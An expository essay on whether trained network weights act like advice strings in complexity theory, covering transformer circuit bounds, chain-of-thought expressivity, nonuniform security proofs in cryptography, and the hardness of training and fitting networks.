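Cube roots show how differently labels, inputs and training can behave. Suppose a published standard includes a large number N, the product of two secret primes, and a grader must judge claims of the form "The cube root of x modulo N is odd." The cube root is the number y whose cube leaves remainder x on division by N. Cryptographers assume that no efficient classical program can judge these claims for well-chosen N. The task becomes easy with a certain number d, which can easily be found from the primes, because x^d leaves remainder y. If N is 33, d is 7. The cube of 5 leaves remainder 26, and 26⁷ leaves remainder 5.

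So d would be an excellent advice string. But an expert who knew the primes could not convey d by labelling randomly drawn values of x, however many the expert labelled. Anyone can produce the same kind of examples by choosing y at random and cubing it, so a learner that succeeded with them would give an efficient program for the problem, contrary to the assumption. The expert could, however, reveal all of d by choosing values of x that spelled out its digits.

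A sufficiently powerful training procedure would not need that help. Gyurik and Dunjko discuss a learning problem based on cube roots in which only training requires a quantum computer, and the finished model runs on an ordinary one. *Unconditional Quantum PAC Learning Advantage in the Large Error Regime* (2026) describes similar results, which depend on unproved assumptions such as the hardness of factoring. These cases count against the view that a model's advantage always comes from the data. An ordinary program could have produced everything in the examples, and the advantage comes from the computation during training.

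A labelling program may also be slow, like the one that builds chess tablebases. Its labels can then contain results that neither the training procedure nor the grader had time to compute. But as with other advice from a bounded machine, the grader cannot solve a problem that the labelling program could not have solved itself.

### Labels from measurements and from experts

Because the universe is quantum mechanical, laboratory measurements may supply training data that no classical computer could obtain efficiently. Huang and colleagues do, however, think it impossible in practice to obtain undecidable training data. If classical programs could efficiently simulate everything in nature, measured labels would not have this advantage over computed ones. A grader that judges predictions about new materials, for example, might be trained on measurements that neither it nor its training procedure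 could have simulated. Measurements can also record facts that do not follow from the question, such as which patients in a trial recovered.

*Quantum machine learning advantages beyond hardness of evaluation* (2025) defines a form of BPP/samp in which a quantum computer draws the examples. Marshall and colleagues show that if a quantum computer can efficiently produce the right labels, the problem stays within BQP, so the grader is limited here too and could at best match a quantum computer.

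Measurements may also give a classical learner nothing it can use. In the example with p² coefficients, a short list of numbers summarises the process, but other processes may have no such summary. Gyurik and Dunjko show that if no advice string of polynomial length lets a classical program predict the labels on most inputs, no efficient classical learner can predict them either, however it uses the examples. They describe how several standard models of interacting particles could produce such cases. They also construct a family of physical systems whose lowest-energy states have properties that, under cryptographic assumptions, no classical learner can predict.

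What human experts' labels add depends on where the experts get their answers. Sometimes the experts' opinion is the right answer, as when a grader has to predict which of two essays a group of teachers will prefer. The labels then contain facts about the teachers that neither the training procedure nor the grader could compute from the essays alone. In other cases experts pass on what they have read or measured, or the result of years of work on a proof, and the labels can contain that information. If an expert works out an answer on the spot by steps that an efficient program could imitate, the label adds nothing in principle, though it may save a lot of time. All this assumes, as BPP/samp does, that the labels are right.

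Expert verdicts also carry little information compared with the size of a model. A million yes-or-no labels contain at most a million bits, or 125 kilobytes, while a trillion 16-bit weights hold two trillion bytes. A grader that encodes thousands of facts about every branch of chemistry must have learned most of them from text.

### Culture as advice

Many people produced that text over a long time. In *Computational foundations of the human world*, Hamilton, Yadav and colleagues (2026) propose studying human societies with the tools of theoretical computer science, and they compare such collective knowledge with an advice string. Writing and other external records preserve solutions, so later generations and new organisations can reuse them instead of starting from scratch. Like advice, culture and norms make many particular problems easier without being specific to any one of them.

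Hamilton and colleagues also compare a growing society, which reorganises how it makes decisions, to a nonuniform circuit family, which may use a different circuit for each input length. For example, a few dozen people coordinating a hunt do not need the institutions that a city needs to distribute food.

They acknowledge that the analogy is limited, because theorists usually define an advice string as the best possible one, and culture is not optimal. They suggest that random or untrustworthy advice is closer to the human case. BPP/samp captures only the randomness, since its labels are right by definition. A grader's training text is also unreliable, because some of it is false. This fits the model of *untrusted advice*, in which the string may be wrong and the machine must guard against being misled. The machine for the undecidable problem simply reads its answer from one bit of advice,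 but a machine with untrusted advice cannot do that unless it has some way to check the answer.

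## The view that a trained network is an ordinary program

A grader's weights stop changing when training ends. They are then a file of fixed size, which a programmer could paste into the source code that runs the network. The result would be a single program that needs no advice string. On this view, a trained grader is an ordinary program, though a very long one, and it is a mistake to call its weights advice.

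### A fixed string is part of the program

A Turing machine's table of rules must be finite but can be any size, so it can contain two terabytes of weights, just as it can contain a line of code. Similarly, a programmer who wants to run the prime test on numbers of up to 81 bits writes the thirteen bases into the code, and nobody would say that the finished software takes advice.

Cabessa and Strozecki make this point in a footnote to their definition of advice, which requires each advice string to begin with the one before it. Under that rule, the strings can change only by getting longer. If they stop growing, the last string works for all longer inputs, and one can write it into the machine, so the advice adds no power. Without the rule, advice can add power even if the strings never grow. The undecidable problem about Turing machines needs only one bit of advice per length, but the bit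 keeps changing, and no finite program can contain the whole sequence. Advice adds power because it keeps changing as inputs get longer, which a finished grader's weights do not do.

A single grader is itself an ordinary program, so it cannot reach verdicts that no ordinary program could reach. This holds even if the training data recorded facts that nobody could compute, because a program can contain any finite number of facts. People might still have been unable to write this particular program without the training.

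### Do successive models form a series?

Fortnow's argument on the blog *Computational Complexity* concerns a series of increasingly large networks rather than a single network. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) give this idea some support in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, where they observe that developers commonly enlarge a model to handle longer inputs. Some designs require this. The 2019 GPT design learns a separate list of numbers for each position in the text, so a longer text needs more weights. But Li and colleagues also call the question somewhat ill-defined, because nobody has been able to lengthen inputs without limit, and it is unclear whether models would have to keep growing.

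Real generations of models fit the definition of advice poorly. In P/poly, the length of the input determines which advice string the machine receives, but people send prompts of any length to whichever grader they use. Cabessa and Strozecki also require a machine to give the same output on an input whether it receives the advice for that input's length or for any greater length. Two generations of graders fail this condition if the newer one rejects a short answer that the older one accepted. At least one of them is then wrong, and its weights are not a good advice string for that length.

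A more basic difficulty is that there have been only finitely many generations, so one program could contain all their weights and code to pick the right set. Only an infinite series could go beyond P, and whether it would depends on how the later models are trained. The series is uniform if every later model comes from running the same efficient training script at a larger size, on data that efficient programs generate, but it may not be if each model takes in fresh measurements and human judgements. The models trained so far are compatible with either continuation.

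### Transformers that answer in one pass

Early theorists of neural networks had to work with a family of networks rather than a single one. In *Classes of Feedforward Neural Networks and Their Circuit Complexity*, Shawe-Taylor, Anthony and Kern (1992) studied networks in which each input bit has its own connections. Such a network cannot take a longer input because it has no connections for the extra bits. They therefore used a family in which the nth network has n inputs, as in circuit complexity, and stated their limits on depth and precision in terms of n.

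A *transformer*, the design behind most language models, can use the same weights for texts of different lengths. It turns each token into a list of numbers and adds a *position code*, which marks the token's place in the text. Each layer then applies the same weights at every position. In a step called *attention*, the layer scores the other positions for each position and averages their numbers, weighted by those scores. A theorist can therefore study either one transformer for all lengths or a separate one for each length.

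Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved a bound for each choice. They assume *log precision*, which means that the numbers at each position take up only about log n bits, where n is the number of tokens. A function of c log n bits has only n^c possible inputs, so a circuit can contain its complete table and still have polynomial size. If n is 1,024 and the function reads 20 bits, the table has n² rows, or 1,048,576. Each layer needs three kinds of table: one for the scores, one for the weighted values and one for the step that combines the results. Each table is a circuit of depth 3. The layer also needs two rounds of sums over all positions. If a sum takes depth s, a transformer with d layers becomes a circuit of depth

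3 + (9 + 2s)d,

where the first 3 is for reading the tokens and their position codes. This depth does not depend on n, so the circuits are TC0 circuits.

So far the tables could contain anything, even the values of a function that no program computes. The argument therefore gives only a nonuniform bound, and nonuniform TC0 contains undecidable problems. Merrill and Sabharwal wanted a bound that they could compare with P and NP, so they also assumed that a program with very little memory can compute the functions inside each layer. Such a program can fill in the tables row by row, and a machine with about log n bits of memory can then print the circuit for any n. This places the transformer in *uniform* TC0. The added assumption does not change the circuit used in the nonuniform proof.

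*What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?*, a 2023 survey, traces how theorists tightened these bounds. The strictest version requires a program that can answer any question about the circuit's gates and wires in about log n steps. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers*, proved that version assuming that the weights are the same for all text lengths and that a program can compute each position code in about log n steps. They also restated the result in logic, showing that for any such transformer, a single logical sentence is true of exactly the texts the transformer accepts, whatever their length. The sentence may use "for all positions", "for some position" and "for at least half of the positions". The result also holds for weights that grow with n if a program can compute them just as quickly, so weights can grow with n without acting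 as advice.

Under the strict uniform bound, some tasks are provably out of reach. Eric Allender proved in 1999 that the permanent lies outside the strictly uniform version of TC0, and Merrill and Sabharwal conclude, with no unproved assumption, that log-precision transformers cannot compute the permanent of a table of zeros and ones. So a one-pass grader of this kind, with the same weights for all lengths, must misjudge some claims of the form "Binary digit k of this table's permanent is 1." If each length could have its own weights, no known theorem would rule out a perfect grader. *Circuit Complexity of Hierarchical Knowledge Tracing and Implications for Log-Precision Transformers* (2026) applies the same kind of reasoning to tracking which concepts a student is ready to learn. A proof that this task lies outside uniform TC0 would show that log-precision transformers cannot perform it,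 but whether it does lie outside is still an open question.

Chiang (2024) proved in *Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC0* that transformers remain in this class even with more precise arithmetic. Chiang first considers transformers that compute exactly with fractions and divide their attention equally among the positions with the highest score. Adding n fractions with different denominators can multiply the number of digits by about n. If the position codes have p bits, the numbers have on the order of p × n^L bits after L layers. This is polynomial in n when p is polynomial in n and L is fixed, and TC0 circuits can add, multiply and divide numbers of polynomial length. Chiang proves a similar result for standard softmax attention with polynomially many bits.

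Such results hold only if the position codes are easy to compute. If the code for position n included the answer to the undecidable problem for length n, a very simple network could read the answer from the last position.

A transformer with fixed weights can also receive advice through its prompt. In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal construct transformers that can evaluate a TC0 circuit described in the prompt, and they call a transformer given such a description an *advice transformer*. An advice transformer can solve any problem in nonuniform TC0 if it receives a suitable description for each input length. Here the weights are the machine and the prompt text is the advice, like marking instructions that an operator changes according to the length of the answer.

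### Two theorems about written reasoning

The bounds for one pass no longer apply when a network writes intermediate steps and reads them back, a method called *chain of thought*. One theorem characterizes the problems transformers can solve with a polynomial number of such steps as P, and another characterizes them as P/poly.

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how one fixed transformer can imitate a Turing machine by writing one token for each step of the machine. Each token records the machine's new state, the symbols it wrote and the direction each head moved. The transformer never writes out the whole tape, so it works out what is on the current square by finding the last token that recorded a change there.

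The search needs a workaround because attention computes averages. Averaging the recorded moves gives h/i, where h is the head's position and i is the number of tokens, which changes at every step. The transformer forms the list (h/i, 1/i, −h/i, −1/i) and rescales it to length 1, which removes i. For h = 3, the result is the same whether i is 5 or 50. To compare two such lists, the transformer multiplies matching entries and adds the products. The total is 1 if the positions are equal and smaller if they are not. For positions 3 and 2, it is about 0.99. Attention can therefore select the tokens whose positions match, and a similar method selects the latest of them. The machine's rules, stored in the weights, then determine the next token.

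An ordinary program can also imitate the transformer. If the transformer writes t tokens, it makes n + t passes, and each pass compares one position with at most n + t others. This takes about (n + t)² operations on short numbers, which is polynomial in n if t is. Together, the two simulations show that transformers of this kind solve exactly the problems in P. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) restates the equivalence for polynomially many steps and log precision. The proof that a transformer can imitate a program uses an idealised form of attention and a slightly more flexible rescaling step than standard transformers have.

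Li and colleagues allow a different transformer for every input length. Their construction stores a circuit in the position codes. Each code gives the type of the next gate to compute and the nodes that feed it. The transformer uses attention to fetch the values of those nodes, computes the gate and writes the result as the next token.

The four-gate circuit that checks whether two bits differ shows how this works. The input bits are at positions 1 and 2. The code at position 2 stands for "OR of 1 and 2", at position 3 for "AND of 1 and 2", at position 4 for "NOT of 4", and at position 5 for "AND of 3 and 5". On the input 1, 0, the transformer writes 1, 0, 1, 1, and the last token is the answer. Different position codes would make it evaluate a different circuit. Since the codes can describe any polynomial-size circuit, transformers of this kind solve exactly the problems in P/poly.

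| | One efficient program gives the weights and position codes for every length | Each length may have its own weights and position codes |
|---|---|---|
| One pass | only problems in uniform TC0 | exactly nonuniform TC0 |
| Polynomially many written steps | exactly P | exactly P/poly |

The first column includes the case where the weights never change. The one-pass entry in the second column also comes from Li and colleagues, who allow the lists of numbers at each position to grow polynomially with n.

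The two theorems about written reasoning differ because Merrill and Sabharwal prove that a single transformer works for every input length, while Li and colleagues can use a different transformer for each length. Precision does not explain the difference, since Li and colleagues' transformers solve more problems even though they need only a constant number of bits for each number, fewer than Merrill and Sabharwal use.

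In an appendix, Li and colleagues note that their class shrinks to exactly P if a program must produce the parameters from n. They do not state a time limit for this program, but the result requires one, because a slow program could compute the answers to a decidable problem outside P and store them in the position codes.

What a grader can compute therefore depends largely on its position codes. If the codes come from a simple formula and the weights never change, graders that write out their reasoning can solve exactly the problems that polynomial-time programs can. If training sets a separate code for each position, the codes can contain information that no short formula gives. However, these codes stop at the longest text seen in training, and Li and colleagues point out that a code cannot be learned for a position that never appeared there.

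### Conditions that keep advice out

Yang, Watson and colleagues (2025) collect methods for writing algorithms directly into a transformer's weights in *The Transformer Cookbook*. They let position codes and precision depend on the input length n, and they let the number and values of the weights depend on a maximum length N. They ask anyone who uses such a dependence to state how hard it is to compute, because without a limit these constructions could decide undecidable problems. One limit they suggest is that a program should be able to compute the weights and position codes for lengths up to N in time polynomial in log N. For a maximum of a million tokens, log₂ N is about 20.

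*On the Reasoning Abilities of Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025) uses a separate transformer for each length but requires the same two programs to work for every length. One receives N ones and prints the transformer for length N. The other receives N ones and a position n in binary, and prints the code for that position. Both may use only about log N bits of memory. Both need a limit because advice could enter through either the weights or the position codes. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) uses a more general version of the definition that lets the theorist choose the limit on the two programs. Its transformers may grow with the input, but the same two programs must construct all of them.

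### Does a single finite grader have a complexity class?

All these theorems concern inputs of unlimited length, but a grader with a maximum prompt length can receive only finitely many prompts. Some program contains the right verdict for each of them in a table, so the task restricted to those prompts is in P and in much smaller classes. Saying that this one grader is a program in P is therefore as uninformative as saying that it takes advice, and the same objection applies to every other view of the weights. The limits on transformers have the same weakness. Merrill and Sabharwal warn that their results apply only when the input length n is large enough, and that a transformer may solve hard problems on short inputs.

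The input length at which these limits matter depends on details that the complexity classes leave out. In their work on logic, Merrill and Sabharwal consider a transformer that spreads its attention evenly over n tokens, so it must represent 1/n. If the number format has too few bits, 1/n rounds to zero. They estimate that a common 16-bit format allows even attention over about 2²⁶ tokens, or 67 million, well above a context window of a million. An 8-bit format allows only about 2,048. The theorem that fixed precision eventually prevents even attention is therefore irrelevant to the 16-bit format at present lengths, but it matters for the 8-bit format on a text of a few pages.

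A single finite grader has no asymptotic class, as the objection says, but running time, program size and the number of stored bits are all defined at a fixed input length, so we can compare them directly. Suppose a grader must judge whether numbers are prime. It could use a table with one bit for each number, or it could run the Miller–Rabin test with a fixed list of bases (2, 7 and 61 for 32-bit numbers, and the first thirteen primes for 64-bit numbers).

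| Method | Stored bits | Work for each number |
|---|---|---|
| Table, 32-bit numbers | 4.3 billion | one lookup |
| Test, 32-bit numbers | 11 for the bases, plus a short program | at most about 200 multiplications |
| Table, 64-bit numbers | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | one lookup |
| Test, 64-bit numbers | 55 for the bases, plus the same program | at most about 1,700 multiplications |

The work figures are based on up to two multiplications per bit for each base, with a division after each multiplication to find the remainder. Going from 32 to 64 bits makes the table about four billion times larger but increases the test's work less than ninefold.

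A trillion 16-bit weights could store the 32-bit table more than 3,700 times over, so the network's size does not show which method a perfect 32-bit grader uses. The 64-bit table would fill more than a million such networks, so a grader of this size that judged every 64-bit number correctly could not be using the plain table. This conclusion needs no assumption about longer inputs. The grader could still combine the two methods, for example by testing with base 2 alone and storing a list of the composites that pass, such as 2,047.

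The test can try its bases in parallel, but for each base it has to square one remainder after another, up to 63 times for a 64-bit number. Li and colleagues, relying on an assumption from cryptography, treat repeated squaring as a task that parallel computation cannot speed up much. They trained small transformers to do it with prime moduli below 1,000. The transformers had difficulty learning the task when they had to answer immediately, but even a single layer was enough when they wrote down each remainder. A grader that answers in one pass has to do the whole chain of squarings within its layers, no matter how many bits its weights can store.

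## Can training find weights that are known to exist?

A problem belongs to P/poly as long as good advice exists for every input length, even if nobody can find it. A grader is useful only if training finds good weights, and this is the first point on which the views differ. Cryptographers have argued for years about the same gap, because fast programs that break widely used systems exist even though nobody can write them down.

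### A short program that nobody could write

A *hash function* turns a string of any length into a short string of fixed length, its fingerprint. SHA-1, for years a US government standard, produces 160-bit fingerprints. Finding a *collision*, a pair of different strings with the same fingerprint, should be infeasible. Rogaway (2007), in *Formalizing Human Ignorance*, points out that this requirement is surprisingly hard to state. There are 2^161 − 1 strings of at most 160 bits and only 2^160 fingerprints, so at least two of these strings must share one. A program that prints such a pair is short and finishes at once. The requirement therefore can't be that no efficient program outputs a collision, because that is false for SHA-1 and every other hash function of this kind.

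When Rogaway wrote this, nobody knew a collision for SHA-1. Researchers in Amsterdam and at Google published one in 2017, after a computation of about 2^63 steps. Rogaway's counting argument guarantees a colliding pair short enough to fit in about twenty 16-bit weights.

Theorists usually avoid the difficulty by considering a family of hash functions and choosing one at random, so that no single pair works for all of them. Rogaway objects that SHA-1 is one fixed function and that nobody claims to have drawn it at random. He keeps the single function and changes the theorems. The usual theorem is that if an attack on some protocol exists, then a collision-finding program exists, which is worthless here because the program exists anyway. Rogaway instead gives an explicit procedure for turning the attack into a collision. For example, many signature schemes sign a message's fingerprint instead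 of the message. If someone forges a signature on a new message, either its fingerprint matches that of a message already signed, which is a collision, or the forger has signed a fingerprint that the owner never signed. So anyone who knows how to forge signatures also knows how to find a collision or how to break the underlying scheme.

### Should a security proof count programs that nobody can find?

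Cryptographers commonly define the security of a cipher by the best attack that exists within some limit on running time. In *Non-uniform cracks in the concrete*, Bernstein and Lange (2013) argue that this definition makes the standard claims about several ciphers false, although the ciphers are safe to use.

One of their examples is AES-128, a standard cipher with a 128-bit key. An attacker sees the encryptions of two known blocks and has to tell whether they come from AES or from a random shuffling of all possible blocks. The attack appends a fixed string s to the two encrypted blocks and outputs the first bit of their MD5 hash. With a random shuffling, this bit is 1 almost exactly half the time. AES has only 2^128 keys, each giving one output bit, and these bits behave like 2^128 coin tosses, which seldom split evenly. For a typical s, the imbalance gives the attack an advantage of about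 2^−65 over guessing.

About one string in e^2048 happens to give an advantage of 2^−59 or more, according to Bernstein and Lange's formula. There are more than e^2048 strings of 3,000 bits, so we should expect at least one of them to work. But someone looking for it by trial would have to test about e^2048 candidates, a number with 890 digits. A stronger attack finds the AES key itself with high probability in about 2^86 steps, using 2^43 tables with 2^43 entries each. Computing the tables takes about 2^128 steps, which is no better than trying every key.

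Bernstein and Lange propose limiting the work of finding an attack as well as the work of running it. In their definition, a small program B with a limited budget prints an attack A, which has its own budget, and a cipher's security depends on the best success that any such pair can achieve. B has to be small because otherwise it could contain a copy of A. They advise against requiring uniform attacks instead, since people use AES-128 itself, not an infinite family of ciphers. They also stress that nonuniform advice is different from advice that is hard to find. For example, a computer search found the thirteen prime bases for numbers of up to 81 bits.

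*Another look at non-uniformity* (Koblitz and Menezes, 2013) calls the nonuniform model "unnatural and undesirable" for security proofs meant to guide practice. Its main example is a 2006 proof by the cryptographer Mihir Bellare about NMAC, a close relative of the common message authentication method HMAC. The proof turns any attack on NMAC into an attack on a simpler function f inside it. At one step the new attack could choose messages at random, but the proof fixes the messages that work best, which exist but which possibly nobody can find. Koblitz and Menezes's *Response to Crypto 2014 Paper by Gaži, Pietrzak, and Rybár* (2014) explains that the proof therefore supports NMAC only if f is secure even against attackers who have built-in messages on which f behaves unusually.

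Bellare's defenders saw no error. *The HMAC brawl* (Bernstein, 2012) quotes the cryptographer Yehuda Lindell, who insisted that the proof was in the nonuniform model and contained no flaw. Bellare wrote to Koblitz that any analysis with concrete numbers is inherently nonuniform. In lecture notes, Bellare and Shafi Goldwasser had also argued that a proof of security against nonuniform attackers is a better result because they are stronger than uniform ones.

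Koblitz and Menezes (2019), in *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security*, reply that the assumption becomes stronger along with the conclusion. The theorem has the form "if f is secure, then NMAC is secure", and in the nonuniform version both parts refer to attackers with built-in advice, however hard that advice is to find. Years of failed attempts to break f are evidence only about attacks that people can find. This reply seems right insofar as the theorem is meant to reassure users, though it doesn't invalidate the proof.

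Bernstein and Lange's definition applies well to graders. A training script is a small program that prints a large network within a budget. The script also reads training data, which would have to count towards its size, because otherwise a small script could copy finished weights from the data. One could then ask how good a grader any script could print with a given amount of data and computation, which is a different question from how good the best possible weights are.

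### A cipher key in the weights

Fortnow gives an example in which good weights certainly exist but training cannot find them efficiently unless a cipher is insecure. The example uses a one-way permutation, a function that shuffles the strings of a given length and is hard to undo without a key. He suggests AES as a model. For a fixed key k, f_k(x) is the encryption of a block x, and the training data are pairs (f_k(x), x) with x drawn at random.

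A model with the key in its weights can predict these data perfectly. Every encrypted block is equally likely, so the model gives each of the first 128 bits a probability of 1/2. It then decrypts the block and predicts each of the other 128 bits with certainty. Its average code length is 128 bits and its KL divergence from the data is zero. A model that treats all the bits as coin tosses has a code length of 256 bits. The decryption procedure is public, so the only secret this model lacks is the key, which would fit in eight 16-bit weights.

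If training on a reasonable number of pairs produced a model close to the best one, anyone could prompt it with a new encrypted block and read the original block from its continuation. Training would then be an efficient way to break the cipher.

The training data contain enough information to determine the key. A wrong key fits two pairs with a probability of about 2^−256, and there are only 2^128 keys, so two pairs almost always leave only the right one. A program could find it by trying every key, but not in any realistic amount of time. The example differs from Fortnow's theorem about pseudorandom data, where no weights of polynomial size would help. Here, a grader with the right weights could quickly judge a claim such as "This block decrypts to x", and someone who knew the key could write those weights by hand.

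Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant had already shown, as Fortnow mentions, that an efficient method for learning circuits in general would break cryptography. They used Valiant's model of *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning. A learner receives random inputs labelled by an unknown function from a known class, and with high probability it must produce a rule that errs on only a small fraction of inputs. Their result holds whatever form the rule takes, so choosing a larger network or a different architecture doesn't avoid it. It also applies to TC0 circuits, so if the cryptosystems it relies on are secure, small TC0 circuits can perform some tasks that no efficient method can learn from random examples.

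Results of this kind are worst-case because the learner must handle every function in the class. But with a secure cipher, an efficient learner fails for nearly every key, and so for nearly every function in the class, on inputs drawn at random. These functions are unusual because cryptographers designed them to hide their structure, and it is unclear how many of the questions people would give a grader are like them.

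### How hard is it to fit a training set?

Other hardness results concern the more modest task of finding weights that fit a given set of examples. In 1988 Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether such weights exist, even for a network of three units in which two feed the third. If P ≠ NP, every polynomial-time method therefore fails on some training sets, but the theorem does not show that such sets are common. It also applies only to networks of exactly three units, so fitting the same examples with a larger network could still be easy.

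In *On the Hardness of Training Deep Neural Networks Discretely*, Doron-Arad (2025) studies networks whose weights must come from a finite list of values, as when engineers round weights to a few bits. Fitting such a network is NP-hard even with one hidden layer and a single training example.

Fitting even one training example can be hard. Suppose a network adds up the values of five units. On the input 1, each unit contributes its weight, which is either 0 or a number fixed for that unit. The five fixed numbers are 14, 23, 31, 46 and 58. If the network should output 100, finding the weights means choosing numbers from this list that add up to 100, which is a case of the Subset Sum problem. The answer is 23, 31 and 46. Five units allow only 32 combinations, but 300 units allow 2^300, and the best known methods still take about 2^150 steps in the worst case. The new algorithm that refuted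 the exponential-time hypothesis doesn't help because, as Fortnow pointed out on Computational Complexity, it speeds up satisfiability but not Subset Sum.

This worst case depends on an awkward choice of permitted values. If the weights could be any numbers, one could set the first to 100 and the others to 0. The permitted values must also be enormous. With 300 units and 16-bit values, no total exceeds 20 million, and a program can quickly tabulate every reachable total. Doron-Arad gives an algorithm that is fast for networks with one hidden layer and few examples when the numbers stay small. Doron-Arad also acknowledges that nobody chooses rounding schemes to make training difficult.

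For deep networks, Doron-Arad proves the stronger result that fitting lies outside NP, even if every weight is 0, 1 or −1. The proof assumes that NP is not contained in BPP and that a conjecture about arithmetic circuits holds. It uses units that multiply and divide, which can produce extremely long numbers.

*Why ReLU?* (Doron-Arad and Mossel, 2026) shows how much the difficulty of fitting a network to data depends on the type of unit. If each of fifty layers squares its input, the number 3 grows into a number with more than 10¹⁵ bits. If each layer only multiplies by 3, fifty layers add about 80 bits. The paper requires the weights themselves to have a reasonable number of bits. Under that limit, fitting a deep network with squaring or other polynomial units is at least as hard as counting the solutions of an NP problem. Fitting is NP-complete for networks with the common ReLU unit, which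 replaces negative numbers with zero, and for networks that round the outputs of their units to a fixed number of bits. In both of these cases, a program can check in polynomial time whether proposed weights fit the data.

In the polynomial case, the worst case is a network built so that the digits of its enormous numbers are hard to predict. Doron-Arad and Mossel warn against concluding that the very large or very small numbers in ordinary training are usually hard to compute.

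### Finding small circuits with an NP oracle

If proposed weights are easy to check, a program with an NP oracle can find weights that fit the examples. It first queries the oracle on whether any such weights begin with the bit 0. If so, it sets the first bit to 0, and otherwise to 1. It then does the same for each later bit, keeping the bits already set. A trillion 16-bit weights would take about 16 trillion queries.

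Weights that fit the examples may still fail on other inputs. Bshouty and colleagues' method for writing advice avoids this. If some circuit of size s is right on every input of length n, a version of the method finds a larger circuit that is also right on all of them.

1. Consider all circuits of size at most s that agree with the examples collected so far. Draw about 8n of them at random, which a randomised program can do almost evenly with an NP oracle, and let them vote.
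2. Search for an input on which the majority is wrong. If there is none, stop.
3. Add that input and its right verdict to the examples, and return to step 1.

By the same counting as in Adleman's theorem, a vote of 8n randomly chosen circuits is very unlikely to be wrong on any input that fewer than a quarter of the circuits get wrong, so each new example almost certainly eliminates at least a quarter of the remaining circuits. If a description of a circuit takes b bits, there are at most 2^b circuits to begin with, and the search ends after about 2.4b rounds. With 1,000-bit descriptions, that is about 2,400 rounds, although there may be 2^1,000 candidates. The final circuit consists of 8n small circuits and a vote, so its size is still polynomial.

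So if P equalled NP, an efficient program could find good advice for any problem in P/poly whose correct verdicts it could obtain. The cipher example shows that, if ciphers are secure, the search is sometimes hard without an NP oracle.

For a grader, the second step may be harder, because the oracle needs access to the right answers, whereas for satisfiability an ordinary NP oracle is enough. Developers do something similar, with no guarantee of success, when they look for prompts that a grader misjudges and add them to its training data. They can do this only where somebody can recognise a wrong verdict.

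### Why does training work so well?

None of these theorems guarantees that training will succeed on realistic data, but it often does. Fortnow says this is because nobody requires it to be completely accurate. He cites the networking researcher James Kurose's remark that the Internet worked so well because it doesn't have to. Engineers didn't need to guarantee the delivery of every message, so they could design much more robust protocols. Fortnow thinks machine learning is bringing about a world he calls "Optiland," in which we get many of the benefits people expected from P = NP while cryptography remains secure.

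Another part of the explanation is size. Doron-Arad notes that a network with freely adjustable weights and more hidden units than examples can always fit its data. For instance, let r(z) be z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The function

f(x) = 2 + 3r(x − 1) − 4r(x − 2)

takes the values 2, 5 and 4 at x = 1, 2 and 3. The numbers 3 and −4 come from subtraction, without any search, and the same method works for any list of points on a line. It works just as well if the values are random, however, so a good fit says little about new inputs. What needs explaining is why training so often settles on weights that also work for questions outside the training set, and the hardness results for fitting do not address that.

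The success of training can be read in two ways. Perhaps most tasks people care about have enough structure for training to find weights close to the best the architecture allows, and the hard cases are artificial ones such as ciphers. Or perhaps training finds only weights that are easy to reach, and there are often much better ones that nobody has found.

The successes fit both readings, because usually the only evidence that good weights exist is that training found them. Failures are also ambiguous. Li and colleagues' small transformers struggled to learn repeated squaring when they had to answer immediately, but this may have been because no weights for a network of that size would compute it well.

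Experiments would be more informative if good weights were known to exist. Suppose a secret set contains 20 of the 100 positions in a string, and a grader must say whether those positions contain an odd number of ones. A small network can do this by counting. An efficient program can find the set from a little over a hundred random examples by solving linear equations. The usual training method, *gradient descent*, repeatedly makes small changes to the weights that reduce the error, but here it gets almost no information about which changes to make. A guess with 19 of the 20 positions right gives the correct answer only half the time, the same as a guess with none right. There are about 5 × 10²⁰ possible sets, so gradient descent can be expected to miss the right one.

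That task still resembles a cipher more than a question about chemistry or law. A fairer test would use the methods that Yang and colleagues collected for writing algorithms directly into a transformer's weights. Researchers could write a realistic grading procedure into one network, use it to label examples, and train a second network of the same design on them from random weights. The first reading would be favoured if the second network regularly matched the first and needed only moderately more training as the procedures became longer. The second reading would be favoured if the trained network regularly did worse, even with plenty of examples. Using a trained network to supply the labels would be less informative, since training has already found weights of that kind.

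Developers can also test a grader already in use directly, by training another network of the same size in a different way, for example on the verdicts of a much larger model. If the new network grades far more accurately, better weights existed and the original training missed them. If several methods all stop at about the same accuracy, better weights may not exist, or all the methods may have missed them.

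## Do weights store answers or methods, and how many?

A grader that returns correct verdicts might store each verdict in its weights, or it might store a method for working them out. This is the second point on which the views of weights differ. People who see weights as advice, or as a digest of the training data, expect to find stored facts in them, while people who see the network as an ordinary program expect procedures. A counting argument limits how many verdicts a network could store one by one, and researchers have examined the internals of several trained networks to see what they contain.

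### How many verdicts fit in a network?

There are 2ⁿ questions of n bits, and each can have the verdict yes or no, so there are 2^(2ⁿ) possible lists of verdicts. For a fixed architecture, weights that take up B bits have at most 2^B settings. If B is smaller than 2ⁿ, at least half of the lists match no setting.

Shannon's bound of about 2ⁿ/n gates comes from the same comparison. Describing a circuit of s gates takes about s log s bits, so there are enough such circuits for all the lists of verdicts only when s log s reaches 2ⁿ. For questions of 100 bits, the bound is about 1.3 × 10²⁸ gates. The bound grows faster than any polynomial in n, so polynomial-size weights cannot hold an arbitrary list of verdicts.

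A network that is allowed mistakes can still need a very large number of bits. Suppose the verdicts follow no pattern, like coin tosses. To get a fraction q of them right, a network needs at least 1 + q log₂ q + (1 − q) log₂(1 − q) bits per question. For q = 0.51 this is only 0.00029 bits, but the total over all 100-bit questions is about 3.7 × 10²⁶ bits.

The verdicts people want from a grader follow a pattern. For example, a few lines of code can decide whether any number is prime. If a grader is reliable on far more questions than its weights have bits, the verdicts must have a pattern and the weights must use it.

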